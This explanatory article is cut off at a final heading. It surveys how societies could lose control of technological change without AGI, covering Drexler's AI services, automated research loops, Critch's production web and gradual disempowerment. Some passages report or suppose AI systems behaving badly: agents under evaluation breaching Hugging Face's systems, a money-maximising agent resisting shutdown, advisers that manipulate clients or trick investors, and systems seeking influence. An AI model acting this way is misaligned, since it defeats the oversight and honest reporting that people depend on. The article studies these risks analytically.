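# Losing control of technological change without AGI: automated research, markets, biotechnology and gradual disempowerment

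## What losing control of technological change means, and what counts as a route without AGI

Technological change is the invention, spread and replacement of tools, machines and methods. Societies steer it, though never completely, with research funding, safety rules, product standards, treaties and sometimes bans. Since the 1950s, writers have asked whether this steering could stop working. In the best-known scenario, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single AI system able to do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, escapes its makers' control and takes charge. In other scenarios, technology changes faster than people can respond to it, or spreads to where they cannot reach it, without any machine setting out to cause this.

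### Three abilities

Control over technological change is the ability to see a change coming, decide on it before it becomes irreversible, and enforce the decision. A society that loses any one of these three abilities loses control. A government may forecast a danger correctly but take so long to agree on a response that the technology is everywhere by the time it acts. Or it may legislate in time but be unable to enforce the law because the firms have moved abroad. All three abilities come in degrees, so a society can have considerable control over new medicines and very little over new software.

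AI policy mostly uses "loss of control" for something narrower than losing control of technological change. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), applies the term where people can no longer reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Both definitions concern control of a particular system. Even if every operator could direct and shut down their own system, people could still have no control over the systems' combined effect on research, markets or the pace of invention.

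### When change counts as rapid

For the question of control, technological change is rapid when it happens faster than the institutions responsible for dealing with it can respond.

AI systems can become much more capable in the time it takes to pass a law. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In its original data, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force, the horizon would grow nearly elevenfold in that time. A law drafted with one-hour tasks in mind would take effect when systems could do eleven-hour tasks. Growth may have sped up since. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on METR's 2026 update, puts the recent trend at tenfold growth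 a year, which would turn the one hour into a hundred over the same two years, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

These measurements are rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and it found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. But the comparison does not need much precision, because even at half the original pace the legislators' hour would have grown to more than three. METR also warns on its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may have no figures for some time after a model's release and may skip some models altogether. These delays and gaps are a weakness in the first of the three abilities, which comes before any decision is made.

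Institutions vary a lot in how fast they respond. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, and the panel released its first thematic brief almost thirteen months later, on 21 September 2026. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows about three and a half times in that period. But the brief dealt with an incident from the summer of 2026, so the panel responded within months once it existed. Much of the delay came from creating the panel, which suggests that the same technology can be too fast for a society without the relevant body and manageable for one that already has it.

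Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the comparison into symbols. They write C_AI(t) for what AI systems can consequentially do at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second. They are candid about the limits of this. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so G is shorthand and nobody can compute it. A widening gap may still leave safeguards with a comfortable margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula does make clear that two different policies can help, slowing the first term or raising the second. Sienicki and Sienicki add that control can become inadequate without AI surpassing people across all cognitive domains,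 since more limited systems pose hard problems if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

### Good, Winner and Collingridge

Three older ideas sit behind most of the present debate, and they concern different parts of the problem.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the idea of acceleration. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". Good thought the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the better-known version, from 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.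 Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument describes a feedback loop, a process whose outputs return to it as inputs. Good assumed a machine better than people at everything, but the argument depends only on the machine being better at designing machines. Systems that excelled at that one activity, and needed people for the rest, might be enough to start the loop. The argument also leaves open how fast the loop would run. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that whether growth in intelligence is exponential depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, the same progress is a straight line. Claims of acceleration therefore need a quantity with a definite meaning, such as the time or cost of a piece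 of research.

The political theorist Langdon Winner asked who, if anyone, is in charge. His *Autonomous Technology* (1977) reports a view common among social scientists and managers of the time, that technology continually develops faster than people and social systems can adapt. On this view, as innovation quickens, predicting the effects of any one innovation becomes more important and more difficult, and planning suffers. The present worry about speed is very similar. But Winner doubted that "change" was the best way to frame the question, and held that many problems about technology would remain if innovation stopped tomorrow.

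*Reframing Technocracy* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) identifies Winner's central question as "What governs?" rather than the usual "Who governs?". The requirements of an advanced technological society may settle most matters whoever holds office. One way this can happen is through what Winner called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have. Mars Hill Audio's *Book excerpt* presents this idea alongside similar remarks by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. On Winner's account, people can lose control without any change in who formally decides and without any machine having goals of its own.

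Historians have been sceptical of the idea that technology has outrun human control. Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, counted it among the intellectual clichés of the time and named Winner and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul as its scholarly exponents. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism that bears directly on AI. Jedlička distinguishes strong technological determinism, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, which accepts that technology and society influence each other but still gives more weight to technical momentum. Jedlička finds that scenarios of gradual loss include only feedback loops that reinforce the danger and leave out those that would dampen it, in which people notice what is happening, organise and push back.

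That is a fair demand to make of any such scenario. It does not refute them, because opposition works only if it comes in time and can still affect the technology. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. The image fits less well when one competitor's adoption of a technology puts everyone who declines it at a disadvantage.

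*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs David Collingridge's argument, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), about when people can control a technology. To avoid its harmful effects, they must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology to avoid them. Early on, people can change it easily but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but the car was hard to change because other technologies had grown up around it and many of them would have to change too.

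Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and recommended corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without predicting how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on the air, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring that effect either. Croy argues that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car in 1990, for instance, were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because people had gained so much experience in between.

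This reply seems right about cars, and it shows why speed matters. On Croy's account, reliable prediction usually comes from a long history of trial and error. If a technology changes substantially every few months, experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next, while firms and governments keep building around whatever version they have. The middle ground that Croy relies on then shrinks, because the technology becomes both harder to predict and harder to change.

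Policymakers now face the same problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on AI risks can entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues also draw the distinction that best separates the AGI route from the others. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, the broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too heavily for decisions or other important functions of society. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes the passive kind more fully.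 People delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or that leave people with little incentive to attempt it. The incentive matters as much as the speed, because a bank that is able to check each automated decision may still stop checking if the checks cost more than they save.

Bengio and colleagues list three requirements for active loss of control: systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A similar combination arose in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal (one that differs from what a system's developers or users want), the capability to pursue it and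 an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel did not predict that this would lead to a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. Passive loss does not require a propensity to undermine control, because it can occur even when systems do exactly what their users ask.

Most of the research concerns active loss of control. In their chapter on control, Bengio and colleagues mention passive loss only in a footnote, though they partly cover similar scenarios under risks to human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) traces passive loss to competitive pressure and strong trust in AI systems' decisions, but reviews only active loss. The evidence on passive loss therefore has to come largely from economics, the study of markets and software, and the history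 of institutions.

### What "without AGI" can mean

The phrase "without AGI" once suggested a world of narrow AI systems, each built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures or trading shares. A natural question would have been whether many narrow systems could together cause people to lose control of technological change while no general system existed.

In 2026 that question no longer matches how people do the work. Benaich (2026) observes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, are doing valuable work in software and science. The agents now doing much of the automated research are general-purpose models, which can both write code and analyse experiments. "General-purpose" is a weaker description than AGI because it means only that a model can handle many kinds of task, but such a model is clearly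 not narrow. If every scenario involving a general-purpose model counted as an AGI scenario, hardly any would count as routes without AGI.

In the AGI story, the system is a single actor with its own aims that gets its way against human opposition, and this role is what sets the story apart. Breadth of ability is also the wrong test, because the same model can play different roles. One operator may run it as an AI service, which performs a bounded task on request, with limited time and resources, and then stops. (The engineer Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services builds general capability out of many such services.) Another operator may let the same model run for weeks towards a loosely stated goal.

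A scenario counts as a route without AGI if people would still lose one of the three abilities even though every AI system did what its operator asked and stopped when told to, however capable the systems are. If the loss requires an agent pursuing its own ends, the scenario is a case of active loss and belongs to a different literature. The Hugging Face breach is a case of active loss on the panel's graver reading, in which agents adopted goals of their own. A price collapse among trading programs is a route without AGI, because it can happen while each program follows its instructions.

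The test sorts scenarios by what they require, and real events can be mixed. Misaligned agents could make any of these routes worse without being necessary to it, and a society that had already stopped supervising its machines would be an easier target for an agent that did have ends of its own. Four routes pass:

- Self-accelerating research: AI systems take over the work of improving AI and other technologies, each improvement hastens the next, and results arrive faster than people can examine them.
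- Competition: firms and states hand decisions to AI because rivals who do so pull ahead, until human participation counts for little in the economy, the culture or the state, an outcome known as gradual disempowerment.
- Machine-speed interaction: automated systems in markets or computer networks react to one another so quickly that the damage is complete before a person can step in.
- Self-spreading biology: people release an organism or a genetic change, perhaps one that AI tools helped to design, which reproduces and spreads by itself, so that no later decision can recall it.

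## The case that automated research can accelerate itself without an agent

Of the four routes, self-accelerating research is the closest to Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a version without such a machine in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was responding to the AGI story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had made familiar, in which the agent gains its power by rewriting itself. Drexler agreed that AI progress could become explosively fast, but he thought a self-rewriting agent might result from that progress and would have no natural part in causing it.

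### From tasks to a loop

The core of the argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, little by little.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all AI research tasks.

Faster research brings better AI sooner, and better AI can speed up more of the research. This feedback loop can start long before machines do everything. Drexler's examples in 2019 were programs that searched for good training settings, better learning algorithms and better neural network designs. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. But a researcher who can test an idea in a day instead of a month makes faster progress with the same insight.

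*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later essay in Drexler's newsletter *AI Prospects*, gives an older example. Training a network requires gradients, the derivatives that show how to adjust it. Researchers once worked these out by hand for each family of models. The software library Theano and its successors automated this work, which opened a specialised field to many more people. Theano sped up AI research a great deal without being an agent.

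The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is a hypothesis, as Drexler says, and anyone who thinks that some human tasks will resist automation can reject it. The conclusion also gives the direction of change but not its rate. Some tasks may speed up much less than others and hold back the whole process, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Growth models and measurement are needed to determine whether the loop accelerates or slows to a stop.

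### Improvement without a self-improver

Bostrom describes a system that improves itself, whereas Drexler separates the system doing the improving from the one being improved. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, and none of these requires competence at everything. A better chip-design program might lead to faster chips. On those chips, a second program might find a better training method, which engineers then use to build the next chip-design program. No program in this chain has modified itself. The improvement is in the tools and methods that researchers share, rather than in any single machine.

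This is easier to accept once we distinguish learning from competence. The two go together in people, but Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and everyone would still call that intelligence. A released AI system can likewise be a fixed piece of software that performs without learning. Self-driving cars show why developers might prefer this. The manufacturer pools the experience of the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. With N cars, experience accumulates N times as fast and the training cost per car falls to 1/N, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

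Drexler also argues that, in the takeover story, a system must become good at improving AI before it becomes good at modelling the world and planning to seize it. Its developers would therefore have an excellent automated researcher before they had a dangerous agent, and could use it for ordinary development. Building the whole research process into one autonomous agent would be harder and would give customers nothing extra. These claims are about what developers have reason to do, which is not always what they do. Drexler expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to.

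### How services add up to general capability

Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In comprehensive AI services (CAIS), this ability is itself a service that develops new services. When a client wants something that no existing system can do, some services clarify the request, others propose and build candidates, and others test, monitor and upgrade the result. Similar services develop these services in turn, a regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite". In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

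Translation is his simplest case. A translator may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another and then stop. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes a hypothetical superintelligent Google Translate that is still a translation app, even though it knows hundreds of languages and can preserve a pun across several of them.

Engineering design is a harder test, because a good design system models the physical world, makes plans and talks to people, which are the features that worried Bostrom. Suppose a client wants a spacecraft. A conversational service turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description. Another service translates this into technical specifications and sends the client questions. The core of the system then repeatedly generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications,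 and it stores useful results in a library for later projects. People and screening services compare the surviving designs, and experience with what gets built informs the next round.

None of these components has the task of improving itself or of steering the world at large. Drexler expects developers who optimise for performance to remove any time a component wastes on things outside its task. Human oversight adds little work, because finding out what the client wants is already part of the job. He admits that oversight may not be enough, since a system can give people what they think they want and still do harm, much as food companies sell products that stimulate the appetite regardless of health.

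### Why the pool of services is not one maximiser

People who discuss AI safety have often assumed that any system made up of rational agents must behave as one larger agent with a goal. The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among risky options meet certain conditions of consistency, there is a function u, called a utility function, such that

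the agent prefers A to B exactly when E[u(A)] > E[u(B)],

where E is the expected value. It is then natural to picture a powerful rational system as one that pushes the whole world towards whatever scores highest on u.

Drexler replies that the theorem constrains an individual service very little. A system satisfies it by never acting, by valuing all outcomes equally, or by acting only once, since it then cannot contradict itself. A translation model is a fixed function from text to text, and the theorem does not imply that it has preferences about what happens after it produces the text.

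The theorem applies even less to the pool as a whole. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and perfectly rational agents can interact and reach an outcome that all of them would rank below some alternative. An old voting puzzle shows how a group can lack a utility function. Suppose three reviewing services rank three designs, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the last as C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each service is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function u can represent them. A client can also take one service's proposal to a rival for criticism, which would be pointless if the two were a single agent.

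These arguments refute the claim that services must form a single maximiser, but they still might. Developers can join services into an agent on purpose, and Drexler allows that it could happen by accident. Whether services would stay separate in practice is a separate dispute.

### Oversight from outside the loop

If people are slow and competitors reward speed, developers seem to have a strong motive for removing people from research. Drexler thinks the motive is weaker than it looks, because human involvement takes different forms:

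- Participation means that people act inside the research process, which may have to wait for them.
- Guidance means that people set objectives and assess results, for example by checking how well new components work in applications.
- Monitoring means that people watch the flow of information, the use of resources and the capabilities of finished components, so that they can intervene if something looks unsafe.

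Only participation slows the loop. Developers could give up participation and keep the other two, so on Drexler's account they could do research as fast as possible without sacrificing safety. He adds that the loop consists of basic research on subjects such as algorithms and training methods, whose products do not act on the world until somebody builds an application with them.

Drexler's claim that monitoring need not delay the loop holds only while the monitors find nothing wrong. When they find a problem, they have to stop or redirect the work, which delays the loop. The claim also leaves out the monitors' workload. Suppose a team can examine 50 new components a month and the loop delivers 5,000. The team still delays nothing, because it is outside the loop, but it sees only one component in a hundred and so hardly monitors the work. Drexler would have AI services do much of the checking,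 which would help, but people would then have to judge how well those services check.

He leaves the details of monitoring to future experience. He also excludes the development of applications from his argument, saying only that many will need extensive human involvement. That is a big exclusion, because people encounter new technology through its applications.

### Tactical and strategic decisions

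Competition might also push people to hand over decisions about what to do with the technology to AI systems. Drexler expects this for tactical decisions, such as steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or executing a trade, where a slow competitor loses. He doesn't expect it for strategic decisions, because strategic plans run for months or years and their quality matters more than how quickly people choose them. A plan that people made slowly can also include very fast responses. For example, American nuclear strategy provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike, but planners have revised it over decades. Even when time is short, a leader can still make the decision, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and the leader can pick one by instinct.

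This only works if the adviser presents the options honestly. Suppose a plan is worth v if the client adopts it and nothing if the client rejects it, and let p be the probability of adoption. Developers who train an adviser to produce results are in effect training it to maximise p × v, and it can raise p by playing down the risks. If they train it to maximise v alone, it gains nothing from manipulating the client. Drexler concedes that the market may prefer the manipulative adviser anyway, since developers who compete for users do well with advice that people like to hear.

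The distinction seems sound for the decisions Drexler has in mind, but it may not last. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority because they will lack high confidence that AI systems would choose as they would wish. Ten years of good advice could give them that confidence, and this reason for keeping control weakens as the services improve. Also, if thousands of firms each automate tactical decisions about pricing, hiring and purchasing for speed, they may settle the direction of an industry without anyone making a strategic decision about it.

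### The risks Drexler concedes

In a chapter titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler argues that AI services can be used for good or harm, so better ones would give more power to people who intend harm, though they could also help others detect and stop them. Some services would be disruptive even without malice, because what helps one person can threaten another's job, privacy or military security. Both sides may have legitimate interests, and better engineering cannot resolve those conflicts. Other services would be seductive or addictive. Companies already use AI to make games more addictive and to tune messages for appeal regardless of truth, and Drexler sees enormous scope for systems that harm people while pleasing them.

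All of these can happen while every system does exactly what its operator asks. The seductive services are an especially serious problem for his account of control, because it relies on human approval for guidance and the victims of these services approve of them.

The remaining risks involve agents. Superintelligent services could help people build the self-modifying agents that Bostrom feared. Coupled services might also develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, which Drexler says is hard to rule out because no clear line separates agents from non-agents. The problem he finds particularly difficult is that people may build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as maximising money. If a money-maximiser stops when its owner tells it to, the danger lies in what owners ask for, and any loss of control is passive. The loss of control becomes active, as in the AGI story,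 if the agent works out that being switched off would stop it making money and resists.

### What language models changed

Drexler wrote the report before OpenAI published GPT-2, and he pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, developers built foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the report mainly for neglecting these models.

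In 2023 Drexler accepted much of this. One model could now translate, summarise, converse and write code. This significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be needlessly complex, though he did not think it refuted the argument. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and language models could readily act out the worst kind of agent because they could imitate many kinds of character. But he kept his central idea, because developers were adapting general models to bounded roles, and the models' generality made this easier. He expected the main threat to come from people who were irresponsible, malicious or hungry for power.

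In Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), generality becomes a speciality in its own right, with large models coordinating many smaller ones. He supports this with some arithmetic about training costs. The computation C needed to train a model grows with the number of its parameters, N, multiplied by the amount of training data, D. Since the best amount of data grows in proportion to N,

C ∝ N × D ∝ N².

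A model a tenth of the size therefore takes a hundredth as much computation to train. The computation needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion or 10,000 of 5 billion, with ten or a hundred times as many parameters in total. This calculation leaves out the work of choosing the data, which requires experts, and of coordinating so many models. Drexler thinks this work explains why specialisation had been slow, and he expects AI assistance to reduce both parts of it. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model uses 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He suggests that "RSI", the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, should stand for "Recursive Systems Improvement".

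Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of two years of essays, makes the same point by asking "where is the self?" He offers the framework as conditional analysis and declines to predict which possibilities will come about or when. In the comments on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader complains that his record of long-term prediction is extremely poor, and another replies that Drexler has almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies will arrive.

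### Karnofsky's PASTA

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*. He used the term PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many working together. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, since something narrower than AGI could be enough.

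His feedback loop covers more than Drexler's. In his account, for most of history new ideas produced more resources, more resources supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop weakened when richer societies stopped having more children. PASTA would restore it because a society can use resources to build more machines that have ideas, far faster than it can raise and educate researchers. Medicine, energy and weapons would then advance along with AI.

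Karnofsky's PASTA must from the start cover nearly every activity that research needs, while Drexler's loop can begin with a few. Karnofsky is also less confident that the process would be free of agents, and warns that systems trained by trial and error might acquire aims of their own. The acceleration does not depend on such aims, so PASTA could be a case of either passive or active loss of control.

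### Guiding a loop and still losing control

Drexler wrote in 2019 that AI development could reach a pace that is "readily controlled" but "has no obvious limits". Both can be true in a single laboratory, because its managers can set the objectives and switch the machines off. Controlling technological change also requires foresight, timely decisions and enforcement, and Drexler gives reasons to doubt all three in his later essays.

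He expects the time it takes to update a specialised model to shrink from months to days, and possibly to hours where performance is easy to measure and the risks are low. Outsiders who inspect models a few times a year would then see only a small sample of the versions. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and reported that such research could be a source of major strategic surprise. The participants disagreed about how likely this was, and some people regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is an open question whether oversight can keep up, and that existing data, mostly benchmarks of what models can do, may not answer it. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of AI research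 spending that goes to capital.

In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler argues that automation will eventually make most things easy to build, so the important choice becomes what to build first. It matters, for example, whether tools for understanding AI systems arrive before more capable systems do. Deciding this is hard because, as Drexler observes, research careers reward visible progress on established measures and organisations resist changes of strategy. Each laboratory may guide its own research loop well towards the same targets as its rivals, while nobody chooses the order in which the world gets the results.

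Enforcement would also be harder if Drexler is right about small models. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he says that limits on computing power will become less effective as training gets cheaper, and that dangerous capabilities could exist outside large models built by conspicuous companies. A coordinating model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources. Regulators usually assume a stable product that they can test and approve, but he describes these systems as changing collections of capabilities.

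Drexler warned in 2019 that failures, abuse and economic disruption would probably come sooner than expected, perhaps in more acute forms. Anthropic, which is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, similarly warns in *When AI builds itself* that the end point of this process, a system that designs its own successor, is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready. Drexler would instead see many services improving a shared technology, but an unprepared regulator would face much the same flood of new systems either way.

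Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people can use the same capacity to respond. Competing models would draft plans, people would choose among them with the help of AI critics, and bounded systems would carry out the choice. Analysts could prepare defensive plans years ahead, ready for leaders to adopt once a crisis had changed their minds. This would save time in drafting and execution, but less in reaching agreement, which people must do themselves. Drexler also predicts that AI will get round obstacles by bypassing inflexible organisations entirely. He means this as good news about getting things built, but the organisations bypassed could include a safety regulator that insists on a year of trials.

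## The case that competition and gradual disempowerment can remove human control

Drexler expected people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because a good plan is worth waiting for. Other writers doubt that people could wait without falling behind their rivals. If firms and governments gain an advantage by handing work and decisions to machines, people may lose their influence through many separate choices, each sensible to whoever makes it.

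### Getting what people can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in a 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*. His first scenario starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure over a short time. He thought a catastrophe would probably not involve a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise.

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would win his vote. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants requires understanding the question, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Christiano also contrasts, for example, reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper with increasing their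 effective control over resources.

The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search far more options than people can. For example, a hypothetical police chief wants the crime figures to fall. Better patrols would cut crime, and therefore reported crime, by 5%. A complaints form that takes an hour to fill in would cut reported crime by 20% without reducing crime. An official might never think of the form, or might be ashamed to propose it, but a program that searches thousands of policies for the largest fall in reported crime would rank it first.

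For a while, people can recognise such failures, improve the measures and forbid the worst abuses. Christiano argues that as society grows more complex, this becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people use trial and error here too and judge the results by another simple measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People really are getting richer, so well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether anything has gone wrong, and they may never all agree that it has.

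Christiano used this scenario to describe what happens if developers fail to build systems that try to do what their users intend, so it only partly counts as a route without AGI. The program that recommends the long form has done exactly what the chief asked. But Christiano also imagines AI advisers that trick the investors they work for into thinking that their money has changed the world. His second scenario, in which training produces systems that seek influence for themselves, is plainly a case of active loss of control.

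On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not later reverse such changes. They would have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves and would have no alternative to it. The system could also stop them, and almost no one active in the world by then, human or machine, would want to go back. If the machines all stopped when told to, the lack of an alternative would be the only remaining obstacle. It could still be enough to prevent a reversal, just as a city may be able to switch off its food supply at any time, but its residents would starve if it did.

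### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focused on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors and no dominant one. Critch's main story is about what he calls a production web.

In one scenario, technology companies start to sell a management assistant, a program that studies a firm's cash flows, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover it can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind their competitors. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Once robotic manufacturers join them, these firms form a network that can run without outside input. One firm develops an engineering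 assistant, which upgrades the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.

Consumers benefit because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on for audits. Courts offer little help because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the web threatens their survival, they rely on it for basic needs and cannot stop it. Eventually, industry uses up or ruins the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

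Critch then retells the story with different details but the same outcome. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep pace and regulators demand detailed reports, but the firms move to countries with looser rules, and strict countries relax their rules or decline. Critch calls such a process robust because it continues when one participant drops out, and agent-agnostic because it does not depend on who performs which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and anyone can walk in front.

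A simple game shows why the production web is robust. Suppose two firms each decide whether their directors will keep reviewing an automated chief executive's decisions. The numbers are invented and represent how well each board thinks it has done.

| | Firm B keeps reviews | Firm B drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps reviews** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A drops reviews** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

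A gains 1 by dropping its reviews whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop their reviews and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they had before. The automated executives may be perfectly obedient, since each has followed its board's instruction to work faster and ask less often.

The game also shows why Critch recommends two kinds of intervention. One is to make each AI system care more about human welfare. The other is to change the conditions in which the systems compete. In the game, a fine of more than 1 for dropping reviews would lead both firms to keep them. Critch suggests that changing the whole group's course can be easier than changing one member's, just as it may be easier to talk all the walkers out of going to the restaurant than just one. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as the routines that keep very reliable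 organisations safe.

Competition alone does not explain why Critch's story ends in human extinction. In the story, each firm's real objectives lie in opaque networks that its developers tuned for productive business, and the web's facilities are too well defended for people to shut down. These details add misaligned systems to the story. Without such systems, competition could still leave people dependent on an economy they no longer direct, but extinction would require owners and governments to let the air run out while their machines still followed orders.

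### Kulveit and colleagues' six claims

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning from firms to society as a whole. They released the full paper in January 2025, and a version appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), a researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

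The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: explicitly, by acting on them through votes and purchases, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
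3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

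The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit control is familiar, but Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A government that needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers has to keep enough people willing to serve and pay taxes. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and no constitution protects it.

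### The economy, and one firm in it

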